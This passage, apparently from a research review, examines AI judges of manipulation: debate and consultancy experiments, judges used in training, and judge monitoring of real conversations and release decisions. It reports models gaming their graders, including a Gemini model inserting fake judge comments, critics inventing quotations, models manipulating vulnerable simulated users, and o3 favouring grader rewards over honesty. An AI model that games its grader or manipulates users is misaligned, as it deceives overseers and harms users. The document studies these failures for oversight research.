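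*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to maths, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and little advantage over the judge answering directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

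Rahman and colleagues then recruited people who already had strong opinions, 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, to judge whether specific scientific claims were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Nearly all of the difference between the methods came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant. The sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between their results was too small to rule out chance.

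In the consultancies, where the consultant argued without an opponent, it often misled people. When it argued for the truth to someone who had started out wrong, it succeeded 75% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood to someone who had started out right, it succeeded 51% of the time. Among mainstream participants, 8.6% of debates ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

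Model judges did about as well as people in these debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it a real participant's background and beliefs and let the debaters see them. But the debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to empathy. The experiment therefore tested how well judges resist one-sided evidence and hardly tested emotional manipulation.

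### The strength of the debaters and of the judge

If stronger models are better at deceiving judges, debate might stop working just when people need it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by giving each model two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater, and comparing both with the model's general capability. Elo ratings are also used to rank chess players, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

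On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. This suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither rating changed much. The pattern also didn't hold in a different kind of oversight, a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it. There, greater capability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the one looking for it.

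Engels and colleagues also estimated what would happen if trusted weak models supervised slightly stronger ones, which then supervised still stronger ones. Across a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game. Debate's success rate is much higher than those of the alternatives they tried, but still too low to rely on.

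In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model explain a true answer neutrally and another defend a false one as forcefully as it could. Neither could reply to the other, which removed most of what makes debate useful. A judge running the same model then chose between the two answers. Across five small open models, the judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. They did so least often when the answers were about 90 to 120 words long.

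This shows that a judge can prefer a confident false answer to a plain true one, but not that the confidence caused the preference. Agarwal and Khanna had no condition in which both answers were neutral, and a small model that shared the misconception would have chosen the false answer anyway. They also told the truthful side to avoid persuasion, a restriction that real debaters would not accept.

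Carro and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested questions several times in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and all four won more often when defending the view they had given earlier. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

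A simpler explanation is that the judge's own opinion probably decided many of the debates, since it chose the same side of a given question about 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. Models trained on similar text tend to have similar opinions, so a model defending its own view may often have been defending the judge's too. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it found those against the writer's own view clearer and more relevant, so a judge that goes by the quality of the writing can't count on insincere arguments being worse.

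### Results with newer models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the same group had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The model judges in the table started with their existing knowledge.

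| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People improved a lot with debate, but their accuracy of 57.6% was still not far above chance. Consultancy didn't help them. Most of the models already knew the facts, so they had little to gain from a debate, and Gemma ended up no better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, a debate made it more likely to keep that belief, and its accuracy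 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

Adding judges improved accuracy more for people than for models. When people voted separately and the researchers gave confident votes more weight, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of model panels, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. Discussion among copies of the same model could make their judgments worse. In panels of three, a lone judge that was right switched to the others' answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge that was wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. On panels that mixed models and personas, lone judges that were wrong switched more often than those that were right.

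*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account of when debate works. A stronger model proposed answers to hard programming and logic problems and argued for them, and the judge could see each problem and proposed answer in full. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points for three pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, and had no effect for the other two.

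On the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said, for instance by running the critic's example through the program. On the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of the critic's greater accuracy from the effect of the judge's checking, but a developer could test for both before relying on a debate.

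Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. One response from an independent critic may therefore be enough. The critic doesn't need to be hostile, either. In 10 of 12 comparisons in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the judge reached the right answer more often when models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. In *SLMJury* (2026), where the judges themselves debated, no group did better than its strongest member alone.

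### Manipulative rhetoric inside a debate

The experiments so far gave the dishonest side a false conclusion but seldom told it to manipulate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added manipulation deliberately. They had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: repeating an early claim so that it would stick, padding the argument, adding logical fallacies, or adding jargon. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes the one accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

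The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14. The four techniques had similar effects, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one alone. Speaking order mattered more, with people naming the right culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

After giving their verdict, only 30% of the participants could say which side the researchers had rewritten. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48% against 63%). Recognising the tricks may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more likely to call it biased.

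The 8.6 points may overstate the danger for two reasons. Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, so they had selected the rhetoric that worked. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never got the chance to point out that the jargon meant nothing or that a conclusion didn't follow, as debate is supposed to allow. The study shows that having an opponent doesn't by itself neutralise manipulative rhetoric, but it didn't test what happens when the opponent responds to that rhetoric.

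### A right answer without recognising manipulation

Liu and colleagues' design also shows why a judge's accuracy in a debate is weak evidence that the judge can detect manipulation. When they added jargon to the speeches accusing the real culprit, a participant who fell for the jargon gave the right answer, so an accuracy score would count that person as a good judge.

A judge can also reach the right answer without recognising manipulation. It may have been able to answer correctly beforehand, as most of the models could in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. Or it may have checked a counterexample from the critic without detecting anything wrong with how the proposer argued. In the fund case, a judge that is told about the 40% loss may correctly decide against the fund and still accept the original message as a fair summary.

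A judge can also recognise manipulation and still get the answer wrong. For example, an argument may combine a real deadline with an unfair appeal to guilt, and a judge that spots the appeal may disbelieve the deadline too.

For a judge to rule on manipulation, the debaters would have to argue about it. One could argue that the fund message misleads the customer, and the other that any short advert leaves things out. If the debater criticising the message had access to the fund's records, it could supply the missing facts, which would probably help the judge detect trickery more than pressure or guilt. None of the debate experiments described here tested this, because they were all about which answer or position was right.

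### What training does to a judge

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and training adjusts it to produce more answers like the ones that score highly. A judge can supply the scores. It can also filter out bad examples before a model trains on the rest. In both cases, the judge's mistakes affect what the model learns.

Suppose a company trains a sales model on messages that changed customers' minds, and uses a judge to remove the manipulative ones. At first, 20 of every 100 messages are manipulative. Twelve use open pressure, which the judge always catches, and eight give a calm, invented reason, which it always misses. The only manipulative messages left in the training data are therefore the calm ones. After some training, the model might write 28 calm deceptions and 2 pressured ones in every 100 messages, even if it has no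 information about the judge. By the judge's count, manipulation would have fallen from 12% to 2% of messages, when it had actually risen from 20% to 30%. The share of manipulative messages caught would have dropped from 60% to about 7%, although the judge itself had not changed.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. Models trained on approval from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get it. Even when only about 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Filtering the training data with a judge model helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the remaining manipulation was subtler.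 The models were older and the users were simulated, but this is the most direct evidence on what happens when a judge of harmful behaviour becomes part of the training.

Maths makes the process easier to measure because researchers can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school maths problems, with a fixed judge's opinion as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table gives the smallest model's results on 200 problems it hadn't trained on, with three judges from the same family.

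| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted, before → after | Answers that were right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest judge, the model learned to write solutions that the judge always accepted and that were nearly always wrong. The strongest judge was much harder to fool, but its approval also rose without the solutions getting any better. The wrong solutions could look entirely normal. The strongest judge accepted one from a slightly larger model in which every step was correct until the end, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

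Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The smallest model still made no clear progress, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve, but its accuracy stayed at about 32% and did not collapse. The larger model gained about five points with this reward and showed no detectable gain with any judge.

### When the persuader trains against the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with much stronger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising.

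The model had learned to influence the judge by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments written as if they came from the judge. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training, and in almost all of them later. With a weakened judge, it wrote comments such as "The judge is convinced". The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had told the model to use these tactics, which are manipulation on most definitions, but the judge rewarded them.

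Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model played both solver and critic, and the critic earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed roughly as accurate as before for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked a little higher and no longer collapsed.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
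| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of what the company lost by using a judge in place of correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the two points, because without correct answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, though some mistakes take more than that to explain. They think that exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless something restrains the players. When the judge was weak, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply restored much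 of the lost accuracy, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

Instructions made little difference in the long run, and what a developer rewards evidently matters more. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but they ended up quibbling as much as the others because quibbling was rewarded. Solvers instructed to give wrong answers likewise learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

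Kenton and colleagues describe a contrasting result from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. All of this evidence comes from maths, and they expect sound reasoning to be harder to tell from plausible or flattering talk on subjects where nobody can check the answer, which include most questions about manipulation.

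### Siding with the grader

Rather than learning one judge's weaknesses, a model might learn more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. It is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader and the developers agree.

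The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore created cases in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leaders value another. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders value honesty, while in the other copy's documents this is reversed. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

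| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the late version keep its promise, while its makers' wishes had much less effect. The late version had already broken the promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any documents, so its dishonesty didn't come from believing that the grader rewarded finishing.

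Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. Most of the tests concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little during training. The study doesn't show that the released o3, which did have safety training, behaved this way.

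A model like the late version might avoid manipulative cues whenever it believed a judge of manipulation was grading it. The judge's verdicts on those texts could all be correct and still be little evidence of how the model treats users when it believes nobody is grading it.

### Measuring with a judge and training with one

A developer who uses a judge only for measurement can test it against human labels and expect roughly the same error rates on similar texts. If the judge misses 20% of manipulative messages, the developer can allow for that. Nobody has selected the messages for getting past the judge, so any that do get past it do so by chance.

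Once the same judge supplies rewards or filters training data, the model's texts change in response to the judge's errors, and the old error rates no longer apply. If the judge then flags less manipulation, the model may be manipulating less, or it may be manipulating in ways the judge doesn't detect, and the judge's scores can't distinguish the two. Choosing the version of a model with the best score has a milder effect of the same kind, even if the score is never used in training.

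The simplest remedy is to use one judge for training and another for measurement, with different wording and preferably from a different company. This can fail if both judges miss the same things, as related models often do. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest it can also fail because a model that has learned to look for graders in general may recognise the second judge as easily as the first. People therefore still need to label some fresh output from the trained model, with access to the relevant background facts. Labels from before training aren't enough, because they cover the kinds of manipulation the model used then. In both maths studies, the researchers could detect the problem only because they had correct answers that the judge never saw.

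A stronger judge helps, but how much is hard to predict. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less. But judges of about the same size from different families varied widely, and even the best of Wang's main judges came to accept around half of the wrong answers. The judge's lead over the model being trained was a weaker predictor, although twelve pairings were too few to settle the question.

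Kenton and colleagues tried three plausible changes that did not help. When the judge compared two solutions, the model exploited the judge faster, because the judge picked winners for reasons other than correctness. Making the model set out its work in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

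Training a critic alongside the persuader is the best-supported remedy that doesn't need correct answers, but someone has to keep the critic from exploiting the judge too. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding critics for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critics improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate test. Being able to recognise the truth evidently wasn't enough to convince a weaker judge of it.

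Correct answers are still the best protection where they exist, and they exist for parts of the manipulation question. A developer who has the terms of an offer can reward a sales model for stating the real closing date, using a simple check that rhetoric can't affect. The judge would then have to decide only what can't be checked against the documents, such as whether the message frightens the customer more than the facts justify. Training would still reward the sales model for swaying the judge on that part.

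## Judges applied to real conversations and release decisions

In most studies so far, researchers chose or wrote the texts, so manipulation was common and someone could check the judge's verdicts. Developers who run a judge on real conversations usually have neither advantage, because harmful cases are rare and privacy rules may stop anyone from reading what the judge flagged.

### What a judge found in 1.5 million Claude conversations

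Sharma and colleagues, a team led from Claude's developer, Anthropic, randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated three risks to the user in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risks were that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgments over to the assistant, or hand over personal decisions and actions.

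The most common severe rating was for risk of false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this severe risk. A moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

These rates don't measure manipulation. False beliefs most often arose because the assistant enthusiastically agreed with something the user already suspected, such as a conspiracy among relatives, and the users usually wanted that agreement. The judge didn't have to decide whether the assistant was trying to get anyone to do anything. In some other conversations, the assistant wrote messages for users to send to people they were attracted to, and suggested manipulative tactics. In those cases, the person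 at risk of manipulation was the recipient, who took no part in the conversation.

In one respect, the task suited a judge that had only the text. The claims that might mislead users were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. The judge couldn't verify whether a user's husband was abusive, but it could detect that the assistant had only the user's account and still claimed to be "100% certain".

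### How well anyone could check it

To test the judge, one person rated 50 conversations on the three risks and on four circumstances that might make them worse, such as acute distress, giving 350 ratings in total. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the person had chosen "severe". Because only one person rated the conversations, the study also couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

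Those 50 conversations can't show how many of the severe ratings in the main study were right. The judge rated 0.076% of conversations as severe for false beliefs, which works out to about 1,140. Because it flagged so few, its false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.076%, but that would be true whether nearly all of the flags were right or nearly all were wrong. Reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations would have settled the question, but nobody read any, to protect users' privacy.

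The researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations, but these summaries still revealed one kind of mistake. The judge was supposed to flag users who treated the assistant as an authority over them. In one set of 539 flagged conversations, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the assistant call them "Master" or act as their servant.

The study also missed some cases. A separate check showed that the small model had discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 rated as moderate or severe, so the published rates are probably slightly low. A larger gap is that the judge rated each conversation in isolation. In 0.048% of conversations, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, it found signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and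 then regretting it. These figures would not include someone who regretted the message a week later and never told Claude.

User ratings wouldn't have caught these problems either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, presumably because many of them already regretted it.

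Sharma and colleagues applied the same judge to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate and severe risks became more common. Because they used one judge throughout, the trend is more trustworthy than any single rate. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

### Questions about conversations that nobody can read

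In spring 2026, outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used the same analysis tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that conversations can end up in misleading categories if a question is badly worded, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

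Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But people use the chatbot in WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. A judge of manipulation tested on film dialogue or invented sales chats could fail in the same way.

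METR had a better check for one of its questions, which asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take. It compared the estimates with an earlier study that had timed developers. Building a similar record for manipulation would need people who knew the facts behind each conversation and what the user did afterwards.

Conversations that users publish themselves avoid the privacy problem. One study that Sharma and colleagues cite used excerpts posted on Reddit to identify six kinds of harmful behaviour by Replika, a companion chatbot. Posted conversations can show what goes wrong but not how often, because users choose which ones to post.

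### Counting attempts to persuade

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a judge only whether a model tries to persuade someone, which is an easier question. The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), measures this. An attempt is any content with the apparent goal of "shaping, reinforcing, or changing" a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

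The test has 600 statements, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. The researchers tell a model to argue for a statement to a simulated user who disbelieves it. After each message, a judge uses the conversation so far to decide whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. A separate model identifies refusals. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 most harmful statements. When the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time.

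Three of the researchers labelled a sample of messages that left out the obvious refusals. The judge, also GPT-4o, agreed with their majority label on 84% of the messages (kappa 0.66). On the most harmful topics, where accuracy matters most, the judge's kappa was 0.55, while the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.76, so the judge was noticeably worse than a person. On harmless factual topics the researchers hardly agreed with each other (0.15), perhaps because it is hard to tell whether someone explaining a fact is also arguing for it.

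The judge could not measure how persuasive a message was meant to be. When the researchers told models to write at a particular strength on a 100-level scale, the judge identified the level 1% or 2% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and it gave certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. Some of the error may come from the models that wrote the messages, since a model probably can't write at strength 63 rather than 64. Even so, a judge's finely graded manipulation scores may be less precise than they look.

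Kowal and colleagues also gave the same conversations to five judges. The table shows how often each judge decided that GPT-4o had attempted persuasion in its first message to each of two simulated users on the most harmful topics.

| Judge | User played by GPT-4o | User played by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 56% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 74% |
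| GPT-5 mini | 64% | 67% |

Every judge found attempts in more than half of the cases, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of judge. But the exact rate varies by judge, and in the last column the lowest and highest rates are 17 points apart for identical messages. Judges with similar totals could also disagree about individual messages.

An attempt to persuade isn't necessarily manipulative. A model might give honest reasons for preferring cake to pie, and a doctor might recommend a vaccine. The harm in this test comes from the conclusions the researchers chose. An argument for joining a terrorist group is objectionable whether or not it is manipulative. So a model that refuses all such requests might still manipulate people in other cases, for example by inventing a deadline to sell someone a fund.

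### Large differences between newer models

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tested three models that were then new. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the other two new models is so wide that using a different judge would be very unlikely to close it.

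The way the researchers ran the model affected the results much more than the choice of judge. Gemini 3 attempted persuasion on about 90% of these topics when set to reason only briefly, but on about 25% with a high reasoning setting. The rate was still 75% after the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, including one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. A published rate therefore means little without the settings that produced it. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about current products.

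### Thresholds for release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further measures. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.1, from April 2026, kept it among the misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to the outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That version also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear sooner.

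*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the manipulation level as exploratory. The level covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. It therefore concerns a model's capability to manipulate, whereas a judge that counts manipulative cues in the model's ordinary replies measures only the model's propensity to do so.

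Experiments with people are closer to what the threshold requires, and Google DeepMind ran them for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four main risk areas. According to Kowal and colleagues, the report found that the model used manipulative cues more than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it was more effective. They object that the odds of changing a participant's mind had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the margins of error were too wide to confirm or rule out an increase.

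The objection is fair, because a test that could easily miss a doubling is poor evidence that nothing has changed. Kowal and colleagues also call greater effectiveness the most likely explanation. That is a reasonable best guess, but estimates this noisy often shrink when someone repeats the study. For a release decision, the practical remedy is to decide beforehand how large a change would matter and recruit enough participants to detect it.

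The later, much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how many participants a developer might need, and which ones. The model changed minds most readily about investments and least about health supplements. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

In the study by Zaman and colleagues, models' rankings on manipulation barely correlated across tasks, and the conditions that most affected manipulation also varied. Task difficulty had the largest effect when models could misstate facts, while instructions and incentives mattered most when they could misstate what they planned to do. A release test that varies only the instructions could therefore miss the effect of task difficulty.

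Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess harmful manipulation and three other large-scale risks before release, and to reduce any risk they find unacceptable. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue for looking at the process as well, because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release but not its effects on the public. In their own experiments, however, cue counts were not closely related to manipulation's effects, so the counts could not stand in for them.

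Other developers have published less detail about how they measure this. Akbulut and colleagues list documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas, but such references aren't test results. Outside tests such as the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval provide some of the missing evidence. King notes that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism separately from its manipulation research, so a poor result on one doesn't necessarily contradict a good result on the other.

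### When most flags are wrong

When a cue is rare, most flags can be wrong even from Google DeepMind's judge, whose scores on clear examples imply a false-positive rate of about 4.6%. Suppose it read 10,000 replies, 100 of which contained the cue. It would catch about 94 of those and wrongly flag about 450 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in six would be right.

As an illustration, not an estimate of actual performance, a judge with a 4.6% false-positive rate on each of eight cues would flag about 31% of cue-free replies for at least one cue if its errors were independent. The judge flagged only 8.8% of all replies when Gemini had a covert goal but no instructions to use cues. Its false-positive rate per cue in use was therefore probably much lower than 4.6%, most likely because ordinary replies resemble the cues less than the test examples did.

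The table shows how the share of correct flags would change with the false-positive rate and the base rate, if the judge always caught 94% of real cases. The middle row uses a false-positive rate of 1.9%, the share of replies the judge flagged in simulated conversations where the model was only trying to help.

| False-positive rate | Flags that are right, if 1 reply in 100 is manipulative | Flags that are right, if 1 reply in 1,000 is manipulative |
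|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 17% | 2% |
| 1.9% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 48% |

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a false alarm, because each reply is another chance for one. If a judge wrongly flags 1.9% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one reply in about 17% of harmless ten-reply conversations.

### Which uses can tolerate the errors

Comparing two models is fairly safe if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Let $F$ be the share of replies it flags, $r$ its recall, $f$ its false-positive rate and $\pi$ the true share of manipulative replies. Then

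$$F = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose the judge has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. If it flags 8% of one model's replies and 6% of another's, the true shares of manipulative replies are about 3.8% and 1.6%. The judge ranks the models correctly, but its flag rates make the first look only a third worse when it manipulates more than twice as often.

The order can be wrong if the judge's mistakes favour one of the models. If one model's chattier style raised its false-positive rate by about two points, two equally manipulative models could produce the same 8% and 6%. More data wouldn't reveal this. In *CogManip*, four models' scores differed significantly from the other nine models' across 1,000 scenarios. Those differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the judge could still have mistaken a style for manipulation. The developer should have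 people label some replies from each model and check that the judge's error rates are similar across models.

Choosing which replies people should review is an even better use of a judge. In the example of 10,000 replies, a reviewer would read about 550 flagged ones instead of all of them and find 94 of the 100 real cases. Five out of six flags would be false, but they would only waste some of the reviewer's time, provided that the reviewer has the facts of each case and doesn't simply defer to the judge. Privacy rules like those in the Claude study would prevent this kind of review unless users had agreed to let someone read their conversations.

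Automatic blocking is much riskier. The same judge would block about 450 harmless replies along with 94 manipulative ones, and some of the harmless ones would be important. A warning about chest pain or a fraudulent email has to alarm the reader, and blocking it could do more harm than letting a guilt trip through. A developer could reduce this harm by having the model rewrite a flagged reply instead of withholding it, though rewriting might remove the urgency a warning needs.

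Punishing someone for a single flag would be unfair for the same reason. If a platform suspended every business whose chatbot received one, most of the suspended businesses might have done nothing wrong. A high rate of flags is better evidence. If the judge normally flags 2% of sales messages and flags 30% of one company's, chance can't explain the difference, but the company might still be selling something with real deadlines. Somebody should compare the messages with the terms of the offers before acting.

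A low flag rate can't prove on its own that a model is safe, because the judge may be missing manipulative replies. Checking for misses takes a lot of reading when they are rare. In the example, the judge passes about 9,450 replies, of which six are manipulative, so a person who read 500 of them at random would probably find none. Someone who reads 300 random conversations and finds no problem can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. They would have to read nearly 4,000 and find no problem to rule out a rate as low as the 0.076% in the Claude study.
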